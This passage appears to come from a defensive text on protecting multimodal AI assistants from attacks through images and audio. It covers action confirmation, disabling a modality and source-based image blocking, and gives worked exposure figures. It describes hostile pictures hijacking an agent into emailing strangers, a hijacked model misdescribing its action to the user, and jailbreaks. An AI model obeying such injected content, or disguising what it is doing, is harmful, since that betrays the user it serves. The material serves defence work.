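Confirmation lets the assistant keep a permission but requires the user to approve its use. Suppose the assistant sends 100 emails a month, ten of them to new addresses. Asking only about new addresses cuts the interruptions from 100 a month to ten. Suppose also that, without confirmation, hostile pictures would make the assistant email a stranger in 2% of attacks. If the user approves one in five of these requests without reading them, the rate falls to 0.4%. Confirmation protects her very little if she is interrupted 100 times a month and gets into the habit of approving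 everything.

The confirmation message should come from ordinary software and show the real recipient, attachments or amount, because a hijacked model might describe an email to a stranger as a reply to a hotel. Confirming the final action is also safer than confirming the plan, since the recipient or amount may change after the user approves the plan.

These measures do less against jailbreakers. Narrow permissions prevent a jailbroken agent from reaching other people's files, but they don't stop it from writing a forbidden answer. Requiring confirmation doesn't help when the attacker is the person who confirms.

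### Switching a modality off

The simplest defence is to send the model pictures or recordings only when a task needs them. Withholding them blocks any attack delivered through them, whether it uses words printed in a picture, optimised pixels or a method nobody has discovered yet, and nobody has to judge whether a picture is hostile.

Switching off image input means blocking every route by which pictures can arrive, including emails, web pages, PDFs and tool results as well as the upload button. To prevent attacks on the decoder too, the software has to discard pictures before decoding them. If it converts them to text instead, the words in them still reach the model.

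How much usefulness a system loses when a modality is removed depends on its task. Without image input, an assistant that summarises typed messages may lose almost nothing, but one that reads scanned tickets can't do its job. For an agent that operates a computer, the developer might replace screenshots with the page's code, although text on the page could still hijack the agent. A voice service can transcribe speech before passing it to the model, which removes attacks on the model's audio encoder but loses the speaker's tone and leaves the speech recogniser open to attack.

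Blocking images by source often loses less useful information than blocking them all. Suppose the traveller's assistant reads 1,000 emails in a month, each with one picture, and only 40 of the pictures contain information she needs. If the assistant opens a picture only with her permission, she has to answer 40 requests, and the other 960 pictures never reach the model. If hostile pictures are spread evenly across the emails, this removes 96% of the exposure. The decision to open a picture should depend on her task and her consent, because otherwise an email could persuade the model to open the picture attached to it.

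Disabling a model's image input leaves text attacks possible and doesn't undo its training on images. The model that Lee and colleagues retrained on images would still be easier to attack through text than the original, even with its image input disabled. For a task that needs only text, a developer should therefore also test a text-only model.
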